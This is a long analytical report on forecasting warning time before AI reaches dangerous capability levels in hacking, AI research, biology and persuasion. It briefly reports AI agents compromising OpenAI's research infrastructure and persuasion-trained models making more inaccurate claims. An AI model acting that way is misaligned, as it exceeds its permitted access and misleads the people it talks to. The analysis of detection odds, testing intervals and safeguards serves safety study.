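An intruder with a 5% chance of being discovered at each of 30 steps stays hidden only 21% of the time. Cutting the chance per step to 1% raises that to 74%. Covert work therefore requires a level of reliability closer to what driving requires than to what programming contests do, since a failed attempt in a contest has almost no consequences.

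It also provides worse feedback. The intruder can't reset a real network after raising an alarm, and may not know which step raised it. Defenders sometimes watch an intruder for a while before acting, so the lack of a response doesn't prove that a step was safe. An AI could practise in simulated networks against a simulated defender, which would allow a kind of self-play. But as with self-play in simulated traffic, the skill would carry over only as far as the simulated defenders behaved like real ones.

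The public measurements are much less informative about this kind of work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service used for training. In August, it restricted its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" hacking capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Both events are concerning, but an agent already running inside a company's systems has a much easier task than one that has to break in from outside and stay hidden.

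Some attackers don't need to stay hidden or succeed often. A criminal who tries 10,000 poorly defended targets and succeeds against 1% of them still robs 100, but a spy who wants one particular organisation's secrets can't make up for a low success rate this way. If AI far surpasses people at finding flaws, mass crime could therefore get much worse well before AI can match the best human spies. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first, though the fixes protect only the people who install them.

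### AI research

AI research ranges from work that a computer can check in minutes, such as making code faster, to decisions whose results take years to appear. Testing a new training method is harder than timing code, because an improvement to a small model may disappear in a large one. Judging a choice of research direction is harder still, because nobody sees what would have happened if the money had been spent on another. The features suggest that AI should improve first at running experiments and later at choosing them.

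OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on how agents do at real research tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

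The odds of success rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. By October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length of task agents could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But the mix of tasks changed, so they may not have been comparable. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

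Udinmwen reports success rates that varied widely with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for complex code for serving (running) finished models. An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to recognise when something has gone wrong, while one that writes serving code has to make it both correct and fast on expensive hardware.

Success rates like these also tend to leave out the work that is hardest to check. In a similar analysis in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded those that remained uncertain. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. The use of agents had grown in every category of research, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of what they wrote.

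OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour in November. Those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. The agents carried out research before they contributed ideas, which fits the prediction, but the lag may turn out to be short.

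#### Why a small lead could matter

AI that gets better at AI research, unlike AI that gets better at chess, could improve the models that people use for hacking, biology and other work. Even a modest improvement might therefore change the rate of progress in many fields at once.

Suppose a capability doubles every eight months, and AI assistance makes progress 1.9 times as fast. The doubling time falls to 4.2 months, and the gain over a year rises from 2.8-fold to 7.2-fold. If the improved models then speed up research further, progress keeps accelerating. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

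This can happen even if AI is no better than the best researcher, because a company can run thousands of copies of a merely competent agent. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. That figure measures activity, some of which produced nothing useful. But in a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months' access to the leading agents.

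The factor of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

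Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. It didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. The estimate also covers only clearly defined tasks, where the features lead us to expect the fastest progress, so it could greatly overstate how much faster models are improving at work that requires judgement.

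Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If Claude had done all of this work instantly and everything else had continued at its old pace, research would have sped up by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. Reaching 1.9 would require AI to help a lot with tasks that people still led, or to do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Both are plausible, but the calculation is a reason not to treat the 26% and 1.9 figures as confirming each other.

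#### The reply that experiments set the pace

Research could speed up much less than these figures suggest if it has to wait for experiments. Testing an idea for a large model can occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks, however quickly an agent wrote the code. If a share a of a project's time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

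1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose people spend 60% of a project's time writing code and analysing results, and the other 40% waiting for experiments. Making the coding and analysis ten times faster would make the whole project only about 2.2 times faster, and making them instant would make it only 2.5 times faster. OpenAI likewise says that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks disappear.

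An episode in August 2026 shows how scarce that computing power is. When OpenAI moved work on Astra into a more secure environment, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, because they quickly put many of the chips to other uses, and increases elsewhere offset about 85% of the reduction.

But AI might also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Faster training and serving code would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, and better judgement would let them learn more from each one. If agents halved the waiting time in the example, the project would become 3.8 times faster instead of 2.2. How much experiments hold back progress therefore depends partly on how well agents do this kind of work, and OpenAI's agents still fail at it three times out of four.

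Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That judgement covers only one company and doesn't address what would happen if AI assistance grew much faster than the supply of chips. The evidence so far fits both sides of the argument, since AI is probably speeding up research noticeably, but the acceleration is still far too small to compress years into months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

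### Biology

In biology, written questions and lab experiments can test some of the same knowledge, but written questions are much faster. Once experts have written the answer key, a computer can mark thousands of answers in a second. An experiment with living cells may take days to show a result, and when it fails, it is often unclear which step went wrong. NVIDIA's programming model used 1,024 attempts in one step of training. If each attempt were an experiment that took a week, one lab bench would need almost 20 years to run that many.

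The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), which asks about practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and a correct answer must identify every true one, so guessing almost never works on the longer lists. Experts could spend 15 to 30 minutes on a question and use the internet, but not language models or colleagues.

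The experts averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. As with ImageNet, the answer key consists of people's judgements, which limits how large a lead the test can show. Abundant scientific writing can explain the result even without an easy way to check answers against biology itself, because a model that has read papers from every branch of virology can combine knowledge that no single specialist has.

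The test is also limited in what it measures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The report uses only the text questions, because 172 of the full test's 279 questions need images. Scores from the text-only and full versions aren't comparable, and a model that can reason about a written description may still misread a photograph of a failed experiment.

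#### Helping beginners on a computer

The test doesn't measure whether a beginner could use the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues studied this by giving written and computer-based problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use AI, and the others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

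The models often did better alone than the beginners using them, so the beginners were failing to get the models' best answers or were changing good answers to worse ones. About 90% of participants said that safeguards caused them little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Only ten people worked on the written tests, a small sample even though each answered many questions.

#### The laboratory trial

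A randomised trial in summer 2025 gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on the stages of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

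Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI appeared to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the others did, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis. Participants with AI did get further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced success, made little difference or increased it considerably.

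The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is better evidence against a very large effect. If AI in mid-2025 had turned beginners into competent laboratory workers, as one might expect from the virology scores, far more than four people should have finished.

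This may be partly because beginners can't tell good advice from bad. An expert may notice a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a beginner may spend a week acting on it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a written explanation can't. People who used AI more weren't noticeably better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

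#### Missing skill or wrong advice?

Many people thought the trial supported the idea that *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that is hard to put into words, protects society from inexperienced attackers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) disputes this, drawing on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. It examines one task in which participants first had to make a choice that required only a computer, and then do the practical work.

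According to the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had made the choice correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had actually used a combination that could work, and 41% of those succeeded. Many of the others had received wrong advice from a model about a question that a computer could have helped to settle.

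The 41% could overstate what everyone else would have achieved, because people who made the right choice may also have been better at the practical work. Most of them still failed, so practical skill seems to have mattered too. But the finding weakens the case that the trial measured a fixed human limitation. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They think a new trial could show a larger benefit.

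Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience is a poor security measure because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on specialists' experience rather than on measurements. If they are right, AI could be dangerous just by bringing many more people up to a basic level, even if it never passes the best biologist. Overshoot would then matter much less than it does in mathematics.

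Automation could also weaken the practical barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. AutoDNA shows how an AI system could start to run its own experiments and learn from the results, which would make checking easier, though no faster than the biology allows. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals, and they don't show that a beginner could do dangerous work.

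Tests of everyday laboratory work are also improving. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. Such tasks resemble lab work more closely than questions about published figures do, and they are still quick to mark. But they can't replace another trial in which people do the work, and the models tested in the 2025 trial are now well over a year old.

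In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a larger, fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They evidently thought that the trial's tasks did not cover most of the obstacles to causing an outbreak.

### Persuasion

A persuader's success depends on what people think afterwards, so a computer can't check it alone. Researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, show them a message or let them talk to an AI, and then ask again. They can collect each answer in minutes, but people's opinions vary so much that comparing two good persuaders takes a large experiment. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two messages takes about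 9,800 people for each message.

This check is more direct than the human ratings used in translation, which are only a guide to quality, because it measures the opinion that a persuader is trying to change. A technique can therefore score well even if no human persuader would have thought of it. However, people's survey answers may not match how they later vote or spend their money.

Self-play is less promising. Two AI systems could argue indefinitely, but they might only become good at persuading AI systems, much as DORA learned conventions that other Diplomacy players didn't share. There may also be little room for improvement, because many people have settled views on familiar political issues and no argument, however good, can persuade people who have stopped reading.

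#### Larger models and better training

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether persuasiveness levels off as language models get larger. They had 24 models of different sizes write messages about ten American political issues and measured the effect on nearly 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models less than a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

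The apparent plateau in those results applies to single written messages and to one way of improving a model. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and a different group of colleagues tested 19 models in conversations with almost 77,000 participants on 707 political issues. Conversation was considerably more persuasive than a single message. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by as much as 51%, and changing their instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference.

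One training method used data from earlier conversations to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, then chose that reply. With this method, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The flattening in the first study was therefore at least partly a limit on what increasing model size could achieve, not on persuasion itself. The result also shows that feedback from people can drive progress once researchers have paid to collect enough of it.

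The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Training had rewarded the models for changing people's opinions, whether or not their claims were true.

#### Against paid persuaders

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues compared AI with people in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). While participants took an online quiz, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with them and tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the recommended answer 67.5% of the time when it came from Claude and 59.9% of the time when it came from a person.

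The model was more persuasive than people both when it argued for the truth and when it argued for a falsehood. But the people it beat were online workers with a financial incentive, not experienced negotiators, campaigners or fraudsters. It is also easier to change someone's answer to an unfamiliar quiz question than to change a political belief. The result shows a lead over ordinary paid persuaders on this task, but gives little evidence of how the model compares with the best people. The modest lead fits the features, but it is also compatible with models later surpassing people by a wide margin, which a 2024 model was too weak to show.

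#### Scale without greater skill

An AI that is no more persuasive than a person could still reach far more people on the same budget. Suppose a human persuader costs $20 an hour and holds six conversations an hour, so that each conversation costs $3.33, while an AI conversation costs 5 cents. A budget of $100,000 would buy 30,000 human conversations or two million AI ones. If both persuaded equally well, the AI campaign would change about 67 times as many minds.

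That advantage shrinks if getting someone to take part is expensive. If advertising costs $5 for every person who agrees to talk, a human conversation costs $8.33 in total and an AI one $5.05. The same budget buys about 12,000 human conversations or 19,800 AI ones, only 65% more. Experiments pay people to take part, so their results describe what happens after someone has agreed to listen.

The difficulty of getting people's attention also affects who could benefit most from persuasive AI. An outside campaign has to find an audience and hold its interest. A company whose chatbot people consult every day already has an audience, and so does anyone who can secretly change the chatbot's instructions. Even a small effect on each user could then add up to a large effect across all of them.

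## Forecasting from parity: warning time and its errors

When a test shows that an AI system matches human experts at a dangerous task, a forecaster knows that the system was at least that good on that day. It may be better, because a determined user can often pay for more attempts than the testers did. It probably also reached that level some time before the announcement, since designing a test and writing up the results takes months. Parity alone doesn't show how much time is left before AI can do serious harm.

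*Warning time* is the interval between a signal that people can detect and the level of AI ability that makes serious harm possible. That level can be below, near or above the best human. If the main danger in biology is that AI brings many more people up to basic laboratory skill, parity with expert virologists comes too late to serve as an alarm. Similarly, a criminal with 10,000 poorly defended targets doesn't need an AI that matches a world-class hacker. In AI research, the harmful level could be close to parity, because a company can run thousands of copies of a merely competent researcher. Breaking an encryption method that specialists have failed to break for decades takes more skill than any person has shown, so parity with a good cryptographer might come years before the danger.

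### A worked example

If ability rises at a steady rate, the warning time is

W = d/r − m − u

Here d is the distance from the signal level to the harmful level, and r is the rate of progress. The measurement delay, m, is the time between a model reaching the signal level and anyone reporting it. Finally, u is how far unreleased models are ahead of the public models that outsiders can test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) introduced the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained an average of 0.55 units a year, but the pace roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has since placed a domain expert at 2.54 on a version of this scale, a committee of such experts at 2.97 and a top performer at 4.53.

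The table gives the warning time in months for two possible harmful levels when the signal is parity with a domain expert. The first row assumes a rate of 0.69, a three-month measurement delay and a three-month lead for unreleased models. Each later row changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Harm at top-performer level | Harm at committee level |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 29 | 1 |
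| Rate of 0.55 units a year | 37 | 3 |
| Rate of 1.31 units a year | 12 | −2 |
| Measurement delay of 12 months | 20 | −8 |
| Unreleased lead of 6 months | 26 | −2 |

The rate of 1.31 is 0.69 times 1.9, METR's estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, applied here to the whole field. A negative number means harm becomes possible before outsiders hear of the signal.

Warning time depends most on where the harmful level is. Moving it from top performer to committee removes 28 of the 29 months of warning. If the harmful level is far away, the rate of progress is the next most important assumption, because doubling it halves the crossing time. If the level is close, the measurement delay matters more than the rate, because it removes the same number of months however short the crossing is.

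A 12-month delay is realistic. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had begun to surpass experts in virology a year before the researchers ran their tests.

The lead of unreleased models over public ones is harder to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the June 2026 model as the first public one in Anthropic's Mythos class, so more restricted models of that class came earlier. This lead shortens the warning of what a company, or someone who steals its model, could do. It can lengthen the warning of misuse by ordinary customers, because the company can test a model before releasing it.

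Safeguards on a company's own service can also provide extra time, until anyone can download and modify a model of similar ability. Epoch AI scores GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model from June 2026, at 152 on its public index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 seven months earlier. The true gap may be longer, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

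### A forecast of October 2027

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used its scale to forecast when AI would reach top-performer level on technical and scientific questions. It treated each group of people as another model, fitting the group's published benchmark scores alongside those of AI systems. It then drew a straight line through the three best models at each release date and extended it. The line reaches the top-performer level, 4.53, in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

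That interval is narrow given how little is known about human performance. Most groups of people have only two to four scores, and the "top performer" group has two, both 90%. One is from the best player of GeoBench, a test of identifying where a picture was taken. The other is from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on MATH, a test of competition problems. The lab applied the medallist's score to the hardest level of MATH, although the medallist had answered questions from every level.

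Scores this high are a poor guide to position on the scale. Under the index's formula, someone who scores s on a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α has an ability of

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s)) / α

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, raising the person's score from 90% to 95% moves them up by 0.75 units. The lab's forecast implies progress of about 0.8 units a year after GPT-5, so the higher score would delay the crossing by nearly a year.

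The forecast also assumes that one scale can rank both people and AI. When the lab included all 38 benchmarks, the average person ranked above the domain experts. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have been hard for AI, while experts had taken difficult science tests. The lab therefore removed eight benchmarks. Later in 2026, it published a version with four separate scales. On these, AI had probably passed every group of people in scientific knowledge but still trailed experts at abstract puzzles.

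#### Results since the forecast

So far, AI has kept pace with the forecast. The public index uses different units from the scale that Ho and colleagues published. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the published scale, so one unit is worth about 24 index points. The lab put GPT-5 at 2.81 units, 1.72 below a top performer, who would therefore score roughly 191 on the index. To reach that level by October 2027, the best AI score has to rise by about 19 points a year from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

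Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, gives the record on Epoch AI's index in November 2026 as 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists the best score as 173. These figures imply a rise of 18 or 19 points a year. Epoch's trend line of 14 points a year predicted about 168. Some of the difference may arise because Epoch recalculates the index as new results arrive. The score of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 150 to 152 between two versions of the index.

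Ho and colleagues had extrapolated more cautiously, at 0.55 units a year, and expected a score of only 4.4 by October 2028. The two forecasts are more than a year apart mainly because they assume different rates.

Reaching 191 points would not establish that AI had matched top performers, however, because a single number can't describe a system whose ability varies so much from one kind of work to another. One of the two scores behind the committee's position comes from FrontierMath, where teams of mathematicians and exceptional students together solved 35% of the problems they were given in four and a half hours. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on the test's first three tiers. Yet in November the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

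### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts greatly overestimated how long AI would take to match virologists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

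The forecasters may also have misjudged what parity would mean. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI matched the top team about five years early, but a small laboratory trial that began a few months after o3's result did not clearly show that AI gave beginners the practical ability that would make parity alarming.

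The Forecasting Research Institute handled the trial itself more carefully, asking 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to record how different results would change their estimates of the risk. A result is harder to explain away if people have agreed in advance on what it would mean.

Other forecasts have been wrong in both directions. AI had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, about four months earlier than the institute had extrapolated. Predictions around 2016 that self-driving cars would soon be ready for the public were mostly too optimistic. Forecasters underestimated AI on two tests that a computer can mark and overestimated it on a task where failures must be rare. This fits the pattern across domains, though three cases chosen in hindsight are weak support.

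Forecasts of when AI research will be automated have moved later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, partly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before then. In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, all six of the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. According to Globaia, three months earlier even the most bullish of them had given progress this fast less than a 4% chance.

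The data don't show whether the recent speed-up is a single jump or the start of a cycle in which each gain brings the next one sooner. Globaia reports that if the current pace holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier rate. If the gains feed on themselves, the AI Futures model gives four to five years. The formula for warning time assumes a steady rate, so it would overstate the warning if progress kept accelerating.

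### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks often define dangerous capabilities by comparison with people. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "high" level in biology if it could meaningfully help novices who had basic relevant training create a known threat. The "critical" level included helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's framework at the time included a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

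A threshold based on how much a model helps novices reflects the actual danger better than a test score does, but it takes much longer to measure. A written test takes hours, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks, and by the time its results came out in 2026, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

A threshold based on replacing a worker can be too high. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research at an earlier stage. It also considered a staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people tend to judge such effects poorly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially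 on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability.

Testing at intervals also adds a delay. Anthropic's 2025 framework called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements after initial training. If a model is equally likely to cross a threshold at any time, a six-month interval delays detection by three months on average and six at worst, even if the test itself takes no time. At 0.69 units a year, AI would take about seven and a half months to go from the level of a domain expert to that of a committee of experts. At 1.31 units a year, it would take about four months, so it could go the whole way between one assessment and the next.

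Outside review takes longer still. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, and by then both GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro had set new records on Epoch's index. Testing each major model before the company uses it internally would suit this pace better than testing on a fixed schedule. The company would also have to repeat the tests when it gave a model better tools or let it run for longer, since either change can make the same model more capable.

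### Acting before parity

The best argument for acting before parity is that defences take time to build. Suppose a country needs two years to pass and enforce a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. At 0.69 units a year, AI gains 1.38 units in that time. If harm becomes possible at the level of a committee of experts, 2.97, work on the law has to start by the time AI reaches 1.59, close to the level of a skilled generalist, which the Policy Lab puts at 1.54. Waiting for parity with a single expert would leave less than eight months for that work, even with no delay in measuring parity.

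AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes people who advised waiting for AI to show dangerous capabilities before acting. Waiting would work if defences were quick to build or harm came long after the first clear signal, but in virology, testers found the signal about a year late.

But earlier signals are less reliable. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change. Suppose that a real doubling has a 10% chance of occurring in some period and that the method never misses one. The probability that an alarm is real is then

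0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 0.23

More than three-quarters of alarms would be false. An alarm like this could justify further testing, but hardly a long halt to development.

Whether to act on a weak signal depends on how burdensome the response would be. In the institute's biosecurity study, experts considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated that safeguards against misuse of the models, together with mandatory DNA screening, would cut the annual risk of a large epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. Such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so these measures would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year. If there were only a one in ten chance that AI had this ability, the expected benefit would still be at least 85 lives a year. These are rough judgements about a hypothetical future, but they show how a precaution can be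 worthwhile even if it will probably prove unnecessary.

Safeguards can hinder legitimate users. When Claude Fable 5 detects a potentially dangerous request, it can pass the request to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its main set of benchmarks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic gives an average of under 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they turned on this fallback. Outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5, the version without these extra safeguards, because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Such precautions can delay the next warning unless companies give independent testers access to the restricted model.

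Selective access reduces these harms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. The safeguards are already in place if the alarm is real, and the company can loosen them if it is false.

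A company that pauses development alone takes a bigger risk for less benefit than one that pauses along with its competitors. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, but no later model had led for much more than three months. A company that paused over a false alarm could therefore lose its lead within months. If the alarm were real, competitors that kept going could soon build a model just as dangerous.
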